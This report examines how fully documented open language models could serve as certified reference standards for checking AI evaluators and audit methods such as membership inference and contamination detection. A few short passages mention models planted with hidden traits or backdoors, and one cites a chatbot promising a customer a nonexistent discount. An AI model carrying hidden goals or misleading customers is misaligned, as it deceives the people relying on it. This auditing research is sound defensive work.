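# Fully documented public models as reference standards for AI evaluation and auditing

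## What is a reference standard, and what would one be for AI?

A reference standard is an object or sample with established properties that people use to check or adjust their own measurements. Blood-testing laboratories, steelworks and air-pollution monitors all depend on such standards. Measurements of artificial intelligence (AI) models are called evaluations. An evaluation consists of a set of questions or tasks, the software that puts them to a model, and a method of grading the responses. The scores matter because, according to *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), regulations and company commitments already require risk assessments, and developers use these assessments to decide whether to deploy a model. Regulators may also rely on audits, in which an outsider tries to establish facts about a model that its owner has not disclosed or does not know. A public model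 whose makers have published how they trained it could, in principle, serve as a reference standard for both evaluations and audits.

### How a laboratory uses a known sample

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sells oyster tissue with a certificate listing how much arsenic, cadmium, aluminium and other elements the tissue contains. A laboratory can check its instrument by measuring the tissue and comparing the reading with the certificate. Suppose the certificate lists 100 units of cadmium and the instrument reads 104. If the stated uncertainties are too small to explain the gap, the instrument reads about 4% high.

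NIST also checks its own measurements this way. *Metrological Tools for the Reference Materials and Reference Instruments* (Beauchamp, Camara and colleagues, 2020) shows 19 years of NIST's readings of the oyster tissue, taken as a control while its chemists measured other materials. Five readings, four for aluminium and one for cobalt, missed the certified value. Beauchamp and colleagues attributed the misses to the measurements rather than the tissue, because they occurred erratically and elements with similar chemistry did not deviate together. A reference is useful because, if the sample has not changed, an unexpected reading is evidence about the instrument.

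When the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention refined its method for measuring vitamin D in blood serum, it began to get values slightly outside the range on a NIST certificate. NIST pooled its original figures with newer results from both institutions and changed the certificate. A certified value is therefore a well-supported claim that its issuer may have to revise, and anyone who proposes certified values for AI models should expect that those may need revision too.

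### The vocabulary of metrology

The standard dictionary of metrology, the science of measurement, is the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*. It comes from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which represents eight international organisations. Its entry *5.13 reference material* defines a reference material as one that is uniform and stable enough in specified properties and has been shown to be fit for its intended use in measurement. The word "specified" matters because whether a material is uniform enough can depend on the size of the portion tested. Beauchamp and colleagues give the example of a sediment that is uniform enough for chromium tests on 500-milligram portions but possibly useless for tests on 5-milligram portions.

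Uniformity between samples, which metrologists call homogeneity, means that the specified property has the same value throughout the material, so any jar can be used in place of another. Stability means that the property stays within stated limits for a stated period under stated storage conditions, which is why most NIST materials carry an expiry date.

An assigned value is the figure, with its uncertainty, that a responsible body states for a property of the material. Under JCGM's *5.14 certified reference material*, certification adds documents from an authoritative body that give one or more such values with their uncertainties and traceability. The producer does the certifying, which the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), in *reference material certification*, classes as a "first-party attestation", meaning that the maker vouches for its own product. The reliability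 of a certificate therefore depends largely on the competence of whoever signs it. NIST limits its own discretion somewhat by issuing a value only if its staff are satisfied about what property they are measuring and about the material's uniformity and stability. It calls a value certified only if its accuracy, traceability and documentation also pass.

Calibration, as JCGM defines it, has two steps. In the first, the laboratory measures standards with known values and works out how the instrument's readings relate to them. In the second, it uses that relation in reverse, to turn the reading from an unknown sample into a result. If *f* is the function that takes true values to readings, the first step estimates *f* and the second applies its inverse. (AI researchers also use "calibration" for the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, which is a different thing.)

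JCGM's *2.41 metrological traceability* defines traceability as a property of a measurement result. A result is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a stated reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty. JCGM cautions in its notes to the entry that traceability does not guarantee the absence of mistakes, and that people also use the word for the recorded history of an object, which is a separate idea. A complete AI training log is a history of this kind. JCGM wants the specification of a reference material to record its origin and processing, so the log is worth having, but training logs alone cannot make a benchmark score traceable in the metrological sense.

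Commutability will also be important later. JCGM's *5.15 commutability of a reference material* defines a commutable reference as one that behaves as ordinary samples do under different measurement procedures.

The rule with the largest consequences for AI is in a note to JCGM's definition of reference material. A material without an assigned value can be used to check precision (how closely repeated readings agree), but only a material with an assigned value can be used to calibrate an instrument or check its trueness (how close the average of repeated readings is to the reference value). The vocabulary's example is human serum with no assigned value for its cholesterol content. A hospital can measure that serum every Monday and notice when the readings scatter or drift, but it cannot tell from the serum whether every reading is 10% too high.

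Most public AI models are currently like a serum sample with no certified value. Anyone can download one and run the same test on it twenty times, but until a responsible body states what the score should be, the results can show how repeatable the test is but not whether it is accurate.

JCGM also allows a given material to be used for either calibration or quality assurance in any one measurement, but not both. An instrument that a technician has just adjusted to agree with a sample will agree with that sample, so the same sample can't be used to check the instrument. Similarly, a regulator that used one model to set its scale would need a different one to check that the evaluator was working properly.

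### The model as the sample

To carry these ideas over, one has to decide which part of an AI evaluation corresponds to which part of the laboratory.

| In the laboratory | In AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Instrument and method | Evaluation procedure: questions, prompts, settings, software, tools and grading |
| Reference material | Reference model, with its parameters frozen |
| Unknown sample | Target model, the one the regulator wants to know about |
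| One jar from the batch | One copy of the model's parameters (its "weights") |
| Assigned value | The score a responsible body states for the reference model under a named procedure, with its uncertainty |
| Record of origin and processing | Training data, code, configuration, intermediate versions and logs |

The first row has some official support. NIST describes automated benchmark evaluations as "a common measurement instrument" in its draft guidance on evaluating language models.

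The mapping also separates a reference model from a benchmark, which people could easily confuse because both are public and fixed. A benchmark is a set of questions used to compare models, whereas a reference model is a model used to compare tests and the people running them. Ranking models on a leaderboard assumes that everyone ran the benchmark properly. Somebody has to check that, and one way is to have them run it on a model with a known score.

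*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) applies metrology to AI differently. It treats a medical AI system as an instrument that "measures" the state of a patient, and argues that hospitals should demand that someone calibrate it before use, as they would for any other device. The two approaches don't really conflict, because they measure different things. The clinical system is used to measure a patient, while an evaluation measures the model itself, and its instrument is whatever method produces a number from the model.

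In one respect a model makes a better sample than oyster tissue, because its weights file can be copied exactly and without limit. But an evaluator runs the file with software and hardware, and that combination is harder to keep constant.

The assigned value is the part of a reference standard that is awkward to carry over to AI. The amount of cadmium in a jar of tissue does not depend on how anyone measures it, so any sound method should give the same figure. A model's benchmark score, however, depends on the particular questions, prompts and grading rules used, and has no meaning apart from them.

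Metrology has long dealt with quantities that depend on how they are measured. To find the Rockwell hardness of a piece of steel, a technician presses a diamond into it with a set force and measures the depth of the dent. Beauchamp and colleagues call hardness an operationally defined measurand, which means its true value is the result of the procedure. Measurements are traceable to that procedure, and only results from the same procedure are comparable. NIST still sells steel blocks with certified hardness values, so the fact that AI scores depend on method does not rule out certified values for them.

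NIST certifies this kind of value only where the procedure uniquely defines the property, where a standards body or agency has typically documented that procedure well, and where the people who do such measurements know and accept it. Many AI evaluations fail the first condition. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), says that many evaluations do not state precisely what they have measured. A certificate for a reference model would have to specify the procedure down to the prompt wording and the grading rule, because a changed prompt would mean a new property with a new value.

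### Three uses, and what each needs

A reference model could do three jobs, and they make quite different demands on it.

**Checking an evaluator.** Steel testers use a Charpy machine, which swings a hammer into a notched bar, to measure how much energy the bar absorbs as it breaks. To verify a machine, a laboratory buys a set of bars from NIST, breaks them, and sends back the pieces with a completed questionnaire. NIST replies with a letter that gives the certified values and their uncertainties. An AI evaluator could similarly run the test on the reference model, report the score, and learn how far it is from the assigned value. A large gap would point to a fault in the evaluator's set-up, such as a prompt in the wrong format or a grader that rejects correct answers.

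This job needs frozen weights, a fixed procedure and an assigned value. It does not need the training record, because the evaluator only has to reproduce the model's behaviour, not explain where it came from. Without an assigned value, two evaluators can still run the same weights and check whether their results agree, but agreement would not show that either was right.

Some reference materials define the scale on which other samples are measured. Geochemists use two of them to compare hydrogen isotopes in water. Vienna Standard Mean Ocean Water defines zero, and a sample of Antarctic precipitation anchors the end of the scale that is poor in deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen. Both values were set by international convention rather than measured, so they have no uncertainty. The metal cylinder that defined the kilogram from 1889 to 2019 likewise had a mass of exactly one kilogram by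 definition. A standards body could do the same for AI by declaring that two public models mark two points on a scale and asking evaluators to report every other model relative to them.

Frozen weights and a convention that people will follow are again enough to anchor the scale. A training record is not required, but it would be useful if an anchor model did suspiciously well on a new test, since it might show that the questions were in the training data.

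Before a regulator relies on an auditor's technique for telling whether a certain book was in a model's training data, it should find out how often the technique is wrong. That requires testing the technique on models whose training data is already known. A model's weights alone are not enough, because they don't include a list of the texts used in training. The test needs a published training record, which a fully documented model provides because it is released with its data, code, configuration, intermediate versions and logs.

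There is a laboratory precedent for this too, though it concerns what a thing is rather than how much of something it contains. JCGM calls such facts nominal properties, and counts a DNA compound with a specified sequence as a reference material for one. NIST's ginkgo leaves are another example. Their identification rests on careful sourcing, a specialist's examination of their form, and a comparison of their DNA with that of catalogued specimens and close relatives. Provenance is part of the evidence, as it would be for a model.

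The training record, however, shows only what went into the model, such as whether a given book was in the data, and not what the model learned. For an audit that looks for a hidden goal or habit, the better sample is a planted-behaviour model, which researchers have trained to have a known hidden trait. The researchers then need to document how they planted the trait, but they can document the original model in much less detail. Their record is a reliable answer key only to the extent that there is evidence the model learned the trait.

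### How metrology came to AI

The call for a metrology of AI is recent, and it began with complaints about benchmarks. Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, compared the field to seventeenth-century microscopy, when scientists built their own microscopes. The people who build AI models still build most of the tests, and Saxon and colleagues wanted a separate profession of "model metrology" to build the tests instead. They were mainly worried about whether scores predict anything useful. In one of their examples, high scores on general benchmarks did not predict that Air Canada's chatbot would promise a customer a nonexistent discount, for which the airline was held liable.

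Their remedy was tests that are tied to a concrete job, easy for outsiders to run, and generated afresh so that models cannot memorise the answers. But if the questions change from one run to the next, last month's scores and this month's come from slightly different tests. Running a frozen model on both versions would show how much the test itself has changed, which makes reference models more attractive.

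In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) proposed a more general theory. Perrier found "little in the way of metrology" in AI evaluation and described a field full of results that nobody can compare. The theory would begin by establishing when numbers are justified at all. Models can be placed on a numerical scale only if "at least as capable as" orders them the way "greater than or equal to" orders numbers. If model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, no single scale can represent them. Perrier also listed reasons why AI is hard to measure, including that systems keep changing, so two different readings may both be correct. Freezing the weights removes most of that difficulty for the reference model, but not for the system being evaluated.

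In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several government AI safety institutes, met in Singapore to agree on research priorities for AI safety. In the metrology section of the document they drew up from the meeting, Song and colleagues noted that researchers had only recently begun to study metrology for AI risk, and that current methods generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. They argued that better measurement would let regulators work with smaller safety margins. They also criticised tests for weak validity, meaning that a test may not measure the ability or tendency it is named after. Reference models can help with standardisation, repeatability and precision, but hardly at all with validity, because ten laboratories may agree perfectly on a model's score in a "deception" test that has little to do with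 deception.

Metrologists have also started to take an interest in AI. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), its working group on measurement uncertainty held a workshop on AI in November 2025 and concluded that the two fields need a shared terminology. The definitions above come from the third edition of the metrology vocabulary. JCGM decided in January 2026 to put a fourth edition to a vote, and a ballot began on 21 April 2026, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*. The new edition will cover nominal properties in more detail, and most facts about a model's training would fall into that category.

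### Does any public body certify a reference model?

The United States apparently has no reference standard for AI. NIST is the natural candidate to create one, since it certifies reference materials ranging from coal to infant formula and houses CAISI. Yet none of the open questions that Keller and colleagues list for AI measurement, which range from the validity of benchmarks to the reporting of uncertainty, is about reference materials or certified models. The closest is how to compare or combine the results of different evaluations.

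NIST's newest testing programme runs models submitted by volunteers on test data that it keeps hidden. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) reports that the programme began in July 2026 with image-analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Testing every model on the same data with the same metrics makes the results easier to compare, but no model in the announcement is a certified reference. NIST is also drafting a standard for documenting AI models and datasets. That standard could one day supply the record of origin and processing that a reference material should have, but it would not assign any values.

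These findings cover American programmes only, and a British, European or Chinese institute may have gone further.

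## Which public models are documented well enough?

Several public models now come with detailed training records. The records matter mainly for testing audit methods, since the other two uses of a reference model do not require them. The main candidates are Pythia, Olmo 3, Apertus, Prelude 9B and a small model called OPEN-1B. Each has gaps or peculiarities that an auditor would have to allow for. Outsiders have checked very little of what the developers published, and they found mistakes when they checked Pythia.

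### What a complete record contains

A language model learns by predicting tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers first train it on a huge body of general text (pretraining), then fine-tune it on smaller datasets to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying rules on AI training, defines a "training transcript" as the settings, the data and the snapshots of the weights saved during training, though an auditor would want somewhat more than these.

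| Part of the record | What an auditor loses without it |
|---|---|
| Final weights | Any way to test the model directly |
| The training data itself | The ability to look up whether a given text was in it |
| Data order | Knowledge of what the model had seen by a given point in training |
| Code for training and data preparation | A view of how raw documents became training examples, including what the filters removed |
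| Configuration | The settings needed to repeat any step, such as the learning rate and batch size |
| Random seeds | The means to recreate the starting weights and the shuffling of the data |
| Checkpoints | The ability to date the appearance of a behaviour, or to recheck one stretch of training without repeating the rest |
| Logs | Evidence of restarts, skipped steps and other events during the run |
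| Fine-tuning data and stages | A way to tell whether a chatbot's habit came from pretraining or from later training |
| Evaluation code | The means to reproduce the developer's scores |

Developers do not all mean the same thing by "fully open". Heineman (2026), a researcher at Ai2, the institute that makes Olmo, lists six things the label covers in lecture slides, including intermediate checkpoints and "all the data". *Instella* (2025), the report on a 3-billion-parameter model from the chipmaker AMD, uses the label for releases that include "data recipes" and preprocessing scripts. An auditor who has only a recipe must rebuild the dataset to check whether it contained a certain book, and the sources may have changed since. Neither list mentions seeds or data order. *OLMo* (2024) is more specific about what the first OLMo release included: more than 500 checkpoints, every metric logged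 during training, and tools for finding which data the model was trained on at each step.

Training logs are an easily overlooked part of a model's documentation. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model whose weights and training code are public, but whose logs and session records remain internal. According to the paper, those internal records establish how the team produced the released checkpoints in more detail than the code can. OPEN-1B is an example of what logs can reveal. Its developers trained it in seven segments because of engineering problems, and the software skipped 10 of its 80,957 steps after spikes in the size of the updates. An auditor could not identify the skipped steps from the configuration alone.

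### The candidates

In this table, B stands for billion and T for trillion. Sizes are numbers of parameters.

| Model | Size | Training tokens | What is public | Gaps and cautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (EleutherAI, 2023) | 16 models, 70 million to 12B | About 300B | Weights, data, exact data order, code, 154 checkpoints per model | No fine-tuned versions; one model's documentation apparently names the wrong dataset |
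| Olmo 3 and 3.1 (Ai2, 2025) | 7B and 32B | About a sixth as many as Qwen 3 32B | Weights, data, code and checkpoints, including fine-tuning stages | Many variants under similar names |
| Apertus 1.0 (Swiss AI Initiative, 2025) | 8B and 70B | 15T | Weights, data, preparation and training code, checkpoints, evaluation suites | Unusual data filter and training objective |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | 8B and 70B | A further 4T (8B) or 2T (70B) | As for 1.0, plus fine-tuning data and the weights after each fine-tuning stage | Users must accept a use policy to download it; the record is incomplete without that of 1.0 |
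| Prelude 9B (OpenEuroLLM, 2026) | 9.1B | About 10T | Weights, checkpoints, configuration, code, logs, scores, data up to the final phase | Final-phase data still in preparation at release; no fine-tuned version |
| OPEN-1B (Gensyn, 2026) | 1.6B | 400B | Weights, data, exact data order, seed, code, a checkpoint every 100 steps | Low scores; no fine-tuned version; relies on a proprietary software library |

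Pythia is the historical example, a set of 16 models that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained on the same public data in the same order, according to its summary of *Pythia*. *Pythia* (2023) describes a published script that lets researchers see the batch used at every training step. The data is the Pile, which *MoPe* (2023) puts at about 300 billion tokens from 22 mostly academic sources. With 154 checkpoints, an auditor can date a change in the model to within about 2 billion tokens on average. EleutherAI's researchers later added 45 training runs with other random seeds, described in *PolyPythias* (2025). Pythia's main weakness as a reference is its age. The models are small and have no chat versions, so they can't stand in for a modern assistant.

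Of the models in the table, only Olmo and Apertus have documented fine-tuning, so only they are candidates for audits of how a chatbot behaves. Ai2's *Olmo 3* promises access to "every stage, checkpoint, dataset, and dependency" and "full traceability back to training data". Here, traceability means a recorded history, not a chain of calibrations. The main danger is confusing one version with another. Three weeks after the release, Ai2 announced Olmo 3.1 Think, made by fine-tuning the 32B Olmo 3 Think for another 21 days on 224 processors. Its score on one test of instruction-following rose by more than 20 points. A certificate would therefore need to name the exact checkpoint, not just "Olmo 3".

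Apertus comes from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its documentation is very good, but it is an unusual sample, partly because of how its data was filtered. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies not to collect their pages. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2026) describe applying the January 2025 versions of these files retroactively to web pages collected since 2013, which removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. The filter covered the million largest English and million largest non-English web domains, and the team treated a site as usable if it had no such file. It is therefore roughly true that Apertus excludes sites that opted out, but an auditor should check the particular site.

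The training objective is also unusual. In ordinary pretraining, the model learns to predict every token. The Apertus team used a variant called the Goldfish loss, which leaves out a random 2% of tokens, to discourage the model from reciting its training data word for word. To test it, they planted passages from Project Gutenberg books in the training data up to 128 times each. They gave the model the beginning of a passage and compared its continuation with the original. On a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1, the continuations scored about 0.18, no higher than the overlap between two unrelated Gutenberg texts.

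Suppose an auditor uses Apertus to test a method that detects whether a book was in the training data by getting the model to reproduce it. The method would miss a passage that appeared 128 times in training, and the auditor might discard a technique that works well on ordinary models. In metrology terms, Apertus may not be commutable for this kind of test. It could still be useful as a deliberately hard case if the auditor also used a model with ordinary training.

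In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining from the same weights with images and audio as well as text, and published a list of the datasets with their versions and licences. The 8B model had a final fine-tuning stage, based on a published charter of values, that the 70B model did not, so a difference between the two may not be due to size.

Prelude 9B is another recent candidate. OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded consortium, trained it on a European supercomputer. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* describes the release as "fully open, end to end" and lists the training data among its contents, but a footnote says that the data for the annealing phase is "still being packed". Annealing is the last part of pretraining, when developers gradually reduce the size of the updates and often switch to better data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance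 via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that models tend to memorize the data they were trained on last, so the missing data is the part most likely to have left traces. Until it is released, an auditor should use the version from before annealing, which OpenEuroLLM also published and whose training data is already available.

Prelude is also a base model, so it hasn't been fine-tuned to hold a conversation or refuse a request. It can't be used to check an evaluator's test of refusals, and a test written for chatbots may give meaningless results on it. OpenEuroLLM planned to release a fine-tuned version within weeks. Some of the documentation still needs tidying, since the announcement lists 35 languages and OpenEuroLLM's page for the model lists 36. According to the same page, OpenEuroLLM saved a checkpoint every 2,400 steps of about 8.4 million tokens each. That is roughly every 20 billion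 tokens, ten times Pythia's average interval.

### What openness indices measure

The European Open Source AI Index, run by a small team at Radboud University in the Netherlands, might seem the obvious place to look for a reference model. Its founders wanted to expose "open-washing", where a company calls a model open based on one feature, such as its licence. They also wanted to address a legal problem, which is that the EU's AI Act regulates open-source systems differently without defining openness.

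*Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) sets out the method, which rates each model as open, partly open or closed on 14 dimensions and adds up the marks, with "partly" counting for half. The European Open Source AI Index uses 14 parameters that cover the data and weights of both the base model and the finished product, the training code, several kinds of documentation, the licences, and how easy the model is to access. On the 2024 scheme, a peer-reviewed paper counts as much as the whole pretraining dataset. In September 2025, the index's entry for Apertus recorded no such paper. One appeared in July 2026, which should raise the score even though the model is unchanged.

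The data marks are also easier to earn than an auditor might assume. Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, distinguishes four kinds of disclosure: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method and the full dataset. Any one of them satisfies the index. A developer who only lists sources can therefore get credit for open data, even though nobody could tell from the list whether a particular document was in the training set. Blankvoort tells readers to check for themselves that the data is open enough for their purpose.

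None of the European Open Source AI Index's 14 parameters covers data order, random seeds, logs, evaluation code or whether anyone has reproduced the model. The rival index described in Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* has the same limitation, since it bases its scores on what developers have made public. Both indices are useful for drawing up a shortlist. In August 2026 the European index listed the YuLan, Apertus, BLOOMZ, OLMo and SmolLM families first, with Pythia and K2 further down. But a high score shows only that the documents exist, and they may contain errors.

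### Has anyone checked the records?

The obvious way to check a model's documentation is to retrain the model from it and compare the weights. Wolfe, in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, writes that Ai2 has published enough to retrain Olmo 3, but nobody appears to have done it. One reason is cost. Another is that floating-point results can vary between runs, so the weights may not match even if the documentation is complete.

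Computers round nearly every result, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Different processors add numbers in different orders, and the small differences grow over thousands of training steps. Retraining a model from an honest developer's record therefore won't normally reproduce the exact weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the record is false.

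The best-documented check of a published record used statistics instead. Models tend to remember later training data better, so Kuditipudi and colleagues took Pythia's training examples in their published order and measured the probability the model assigned to each one. If the order is right, later examples should have slightly higher probabilities; if the model was not trained on the data in that order, there should be no trend. For one model, pythia-2.8b-deduped, which researchers often use to study how training works, the result contradicted the documentation. EleutherAI's documentation says the model was trained on a version of the Pile with duplicate documents removed, but it showed the pattern expected from the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10<sup>-60</sup>.

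An undated blog post, *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, followed this up by retraining the model from its published initial weights. It repeated the early part of training on each version of the data, using at most 16 processors where EleutherAI had used 64. Neither rerun matched exactly. On the closest set-up, the distance from the published weights was 2.36 with duplicates and 2.63 without. In a control on the 70-million-parameter model, which nobody suspected of being mislabelled, the rerun without duplicates came closer, as expected. The post calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive", which seems fair for the retraining alone. Together with the statistical result, the retraining evidence makes the labelling error very likely.

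The control run also drifted quickly from the published model. After 1,000 steps, less than 1% of the full run, the similarity between the retrained and published weights had fallen from 1 to 0.93, even with the right data. The author found that several uploaded copies of the 2.8B models were corrupt. In some, every supposed intermediate checkpoint contained the same weights. EleutherAI helped with the work and was repairing the files.

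Other checks have found more problems with Pythia. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, reran the 160-million-parameter model with its published seed and got a different model. They also found that some of the extra PolyPythias runs are described on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, as differing from the original only in their starting weights, but the released files do not support this description. They trained two models of their own as substitutes. Paulo works at EleutherAI, so this check was not fully independent.

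These errors do not make Pythia a worse candidate than the others. Outsiders could find them because EleutherAI had published the data, its order and the checkpoints, and records that have been examined less closely may contain similar unnoticed mistakes. According to EleutherAI's project page, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, at least one other lab has verified all the results in the Pythia paper. That verification is useful, but it covers only the paper's experiments and does not establish that the weights came from the stated data.

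There is less evidence about OLMo. *Olmo 7B Replication* (Hall) describes an attempt by Marin, another open-model project, to replicate an early version. Marin used OLMo's data but changed one component of the design, so the attempt could show whether the recipe yields a similar model but could not verify the published weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues thanked two people for helping to reconstruct OLMo's training data, which suggests that the public record was hard to use on its own.

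Verifiers can test a developer's claims with less computation than full retraining requires. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed that developers commit to a random seed in advance, and that verifiers look for the brief period after each training step when a model predicts the data it has just seen unusually well. Their methods caught every attack they had found in earlier work on the problem. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, object that such evidence is only probabilistic. A few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, and a statistical test could miss them.

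To remove the rounding problem, the company Gensyn trained OPEN-1B with software that performs every addition in a fixed order on any supported processor. The software also feeds in the data in the same sequence however many machines are running. After each step, it recorded a hash, a short code that changes if even one digit of the weights changes. An auditor can replay a step on an ordinary computer and check whether the hash matches. Since nobody could replay the whole run on one machine, Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps.

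Auditors would need to check a large share of the steps. If a dishonest developer had tampered with a single step, auditors who checked 800 of the 80,957 steps at random would have only about a 1% chance of catching it. In their main text, Donaghy and colleagues describe only checks they made themselves, when they restarted the run and compared hashes for the repeated steps. The replay also depends on Gensyn's proprietary library, so a cautious auditor would want a second, independent implementation.

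The method also made training take about five times as long as it would have with standard software, and Gensyn could train on only a tenth of the data that Ai2 used for a model of similar size. OPEN-1B averages 50.1 on a set of ten standard benchmarks, against 61.5 for Ai2's model. OPEN-1B has the most checkable training record of any candidate here, but it is the smallest apart from some of the Pythia models and would be a poor stand-in for the systems that regulators most want to audit.

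## What can be checked only on a model whose training is known?

Auditors use some methods to infer whether a model was trained on a certain book, whether test questions leaked into its training data, or whether it learned a phrase from a certain document. An evaluator can score such a method only where the answer is already known. The evaluator needs texts that were certainly in the training data to count misses, and texts that certainly were not to count false alarms.

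False alarms can be counted on any model by using texts written after its release, which it cannot have trained on. Counting misses requires texts known to be in the training data, and these have to come from a published training record or from developers who deliberately added known texts. Strictly speaking, then, only the miss rate requires a model whose training is known. In practice, a training record also helps with counting false alarms, because texts written later differ from the training data in other ways.

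### Was this text in the training data?

Methods that try to answer this question go by the name of membership inference. Most of them start from the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text:

*L*(*x*) = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x<sub>i</sub>* | *x*<sub>1</sub> … *x<sub>i−1</sub>*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to each of the text's *n* tokens after reading the tokens before it. Training lowers the loss on the texts in the data, so a low loss suggests that the text was among them. But simple, repetitive text has a low loss even when it was not in the data. One variant divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common compression program, because simple texts compress well. Another subtracts a second model's loss on the same text. The evaluator then sets a threshold and classifies every text that scores below it as part of the training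 data.

Researchers usually report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the method ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

In early tests of these methods, members and non-members also differed in age. The WikiMIA benchmark, for example, treated Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. A model that finished training in 2022 will predict an article about a 2024 election badly, because the candidates and events are new. It will predict an old article on the French Revolution well even if that article was missing from its training data, because thousands of other texts cover the same subject. A method that flags well-predicted texts as members will therefore separate the old articles from the new ones and get a high score without detecting membership.

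In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) argued that this probably explained the high scores in earlier work. They avoided the problem by using Pythia, whose dataset, the Pile, has training and test portions drawn from the same sources. They ran five methods on models of up to 12 billion parameters. No method scored above 0.6 on any kind of text except GitHub code. On the Pile as a whole, the best score for the largest model was 0.558.

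Part of the explanation is that Pythia saw most texts only about once, in a very large dataset, so a single text left little trace. The distinction between seen and unseen texts is also unclear. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in an unseen Wikipedia text also appeared somewhere in the training data. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words in texts that Pythia had seen, the methods classed them as unseen, often with more confidence than for texts Pythia had never seen. An auditor looking for copied books would presumably want a lightly edited copy to count as seen.

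Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, built a stricter test on OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. From Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer websites, Ai2 had kept only posts with at least three votes for the question and five for the answer. The researchers took their members from just above that cut-off and their non-members from just below it, so the two groups were very similar. They could do this only because Ai2 had published its filtering rules. Records of deliberate exclusions also help identify non-members. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) takes its non-members for the first OLMo models from an evaluation set that Ai2 had kept out of the training data.

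Shi and colleagues also matched the two groups on vocabulary and, where they could, on dates. They removed any non-member that shared 20% or more of its 13-token sequences with the training data. Then they trained a simple classifier to tell members from non-members by their words alone, without using OLMo 2. If the classifier succeeds, the groups differ in some way unrelated to training. Its AUC stayed between 0.48 and 0.52 for every kind of text, so the groups were well matched.

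On this test, the best of 18 methods averaged an AUC of only 0.68. Two methods tied for first, including the zlib ratio, which is among the oldest and simplest. When Shi and colleagues dropped the matching and drew members at random, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the plain loss method gained 0.29 while the zlib method lost 0.31. A badly matched test can understate a method's accuracy as well as overstate it, and no simple correction will fix this.

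The average of 0.68 also combines very different results for different kinds of text. Among the methods that did reasonably well overall, the mean AUC was 0.86 on three sets of purpose-written maths problems and 0.59 on everything else. On one of those sets, a collection of school word problems called GSM8K, five methods scored between 0.95 and 1.00 when the model was Olmo 3. An evaluator who had run only that test would think them nearly perfect.

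In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained open models on ordinary web text into which they had inserted passages from books, invented biographies and benchmark questions. They chose at random whether to insert each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so members and non-members could not differ systematically in date or topic. The table gives the results for their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens. Each range covers four methods and three kinds of text.

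| Copies in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 to 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.95 to 1.00 |

These methods can hardly help an author who wants to know whether a company trained once on one novel, but they could help with a text that hundreds of websites had copied. The kind of text also matters. In OLMo-Detect, the web pages appeared about nine times each and were still harder to detect than one set of maths problems that appeared about one and a half times each. Wei and colleagues also found that models memorise a text less well if the rest of the dataset is larger, and can forget it if it appears only early in training. A membership test therefore has no single error rate, and anyone who certified such a test would have to state the kind of text, the number of copies and the size of the dataset.

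### Did the test questions leak?

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions were in the model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory. An auditor who suspects contamination has many texts to test, which should make it easier to detect. The statistical check that exposed Pythia's labelling error added up a faint signal over many texts, and a technique called dataset inference does something similar for benchmarks. It computes membership scores for the suspect questions and for a comparison set the model has not seen, then tests whether the two sets of scores differ by more than chance would explain.

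*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested dataset inference and two other detectors on Pythia, OLMo 2 and several medical and Polish-language models. Only 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct.

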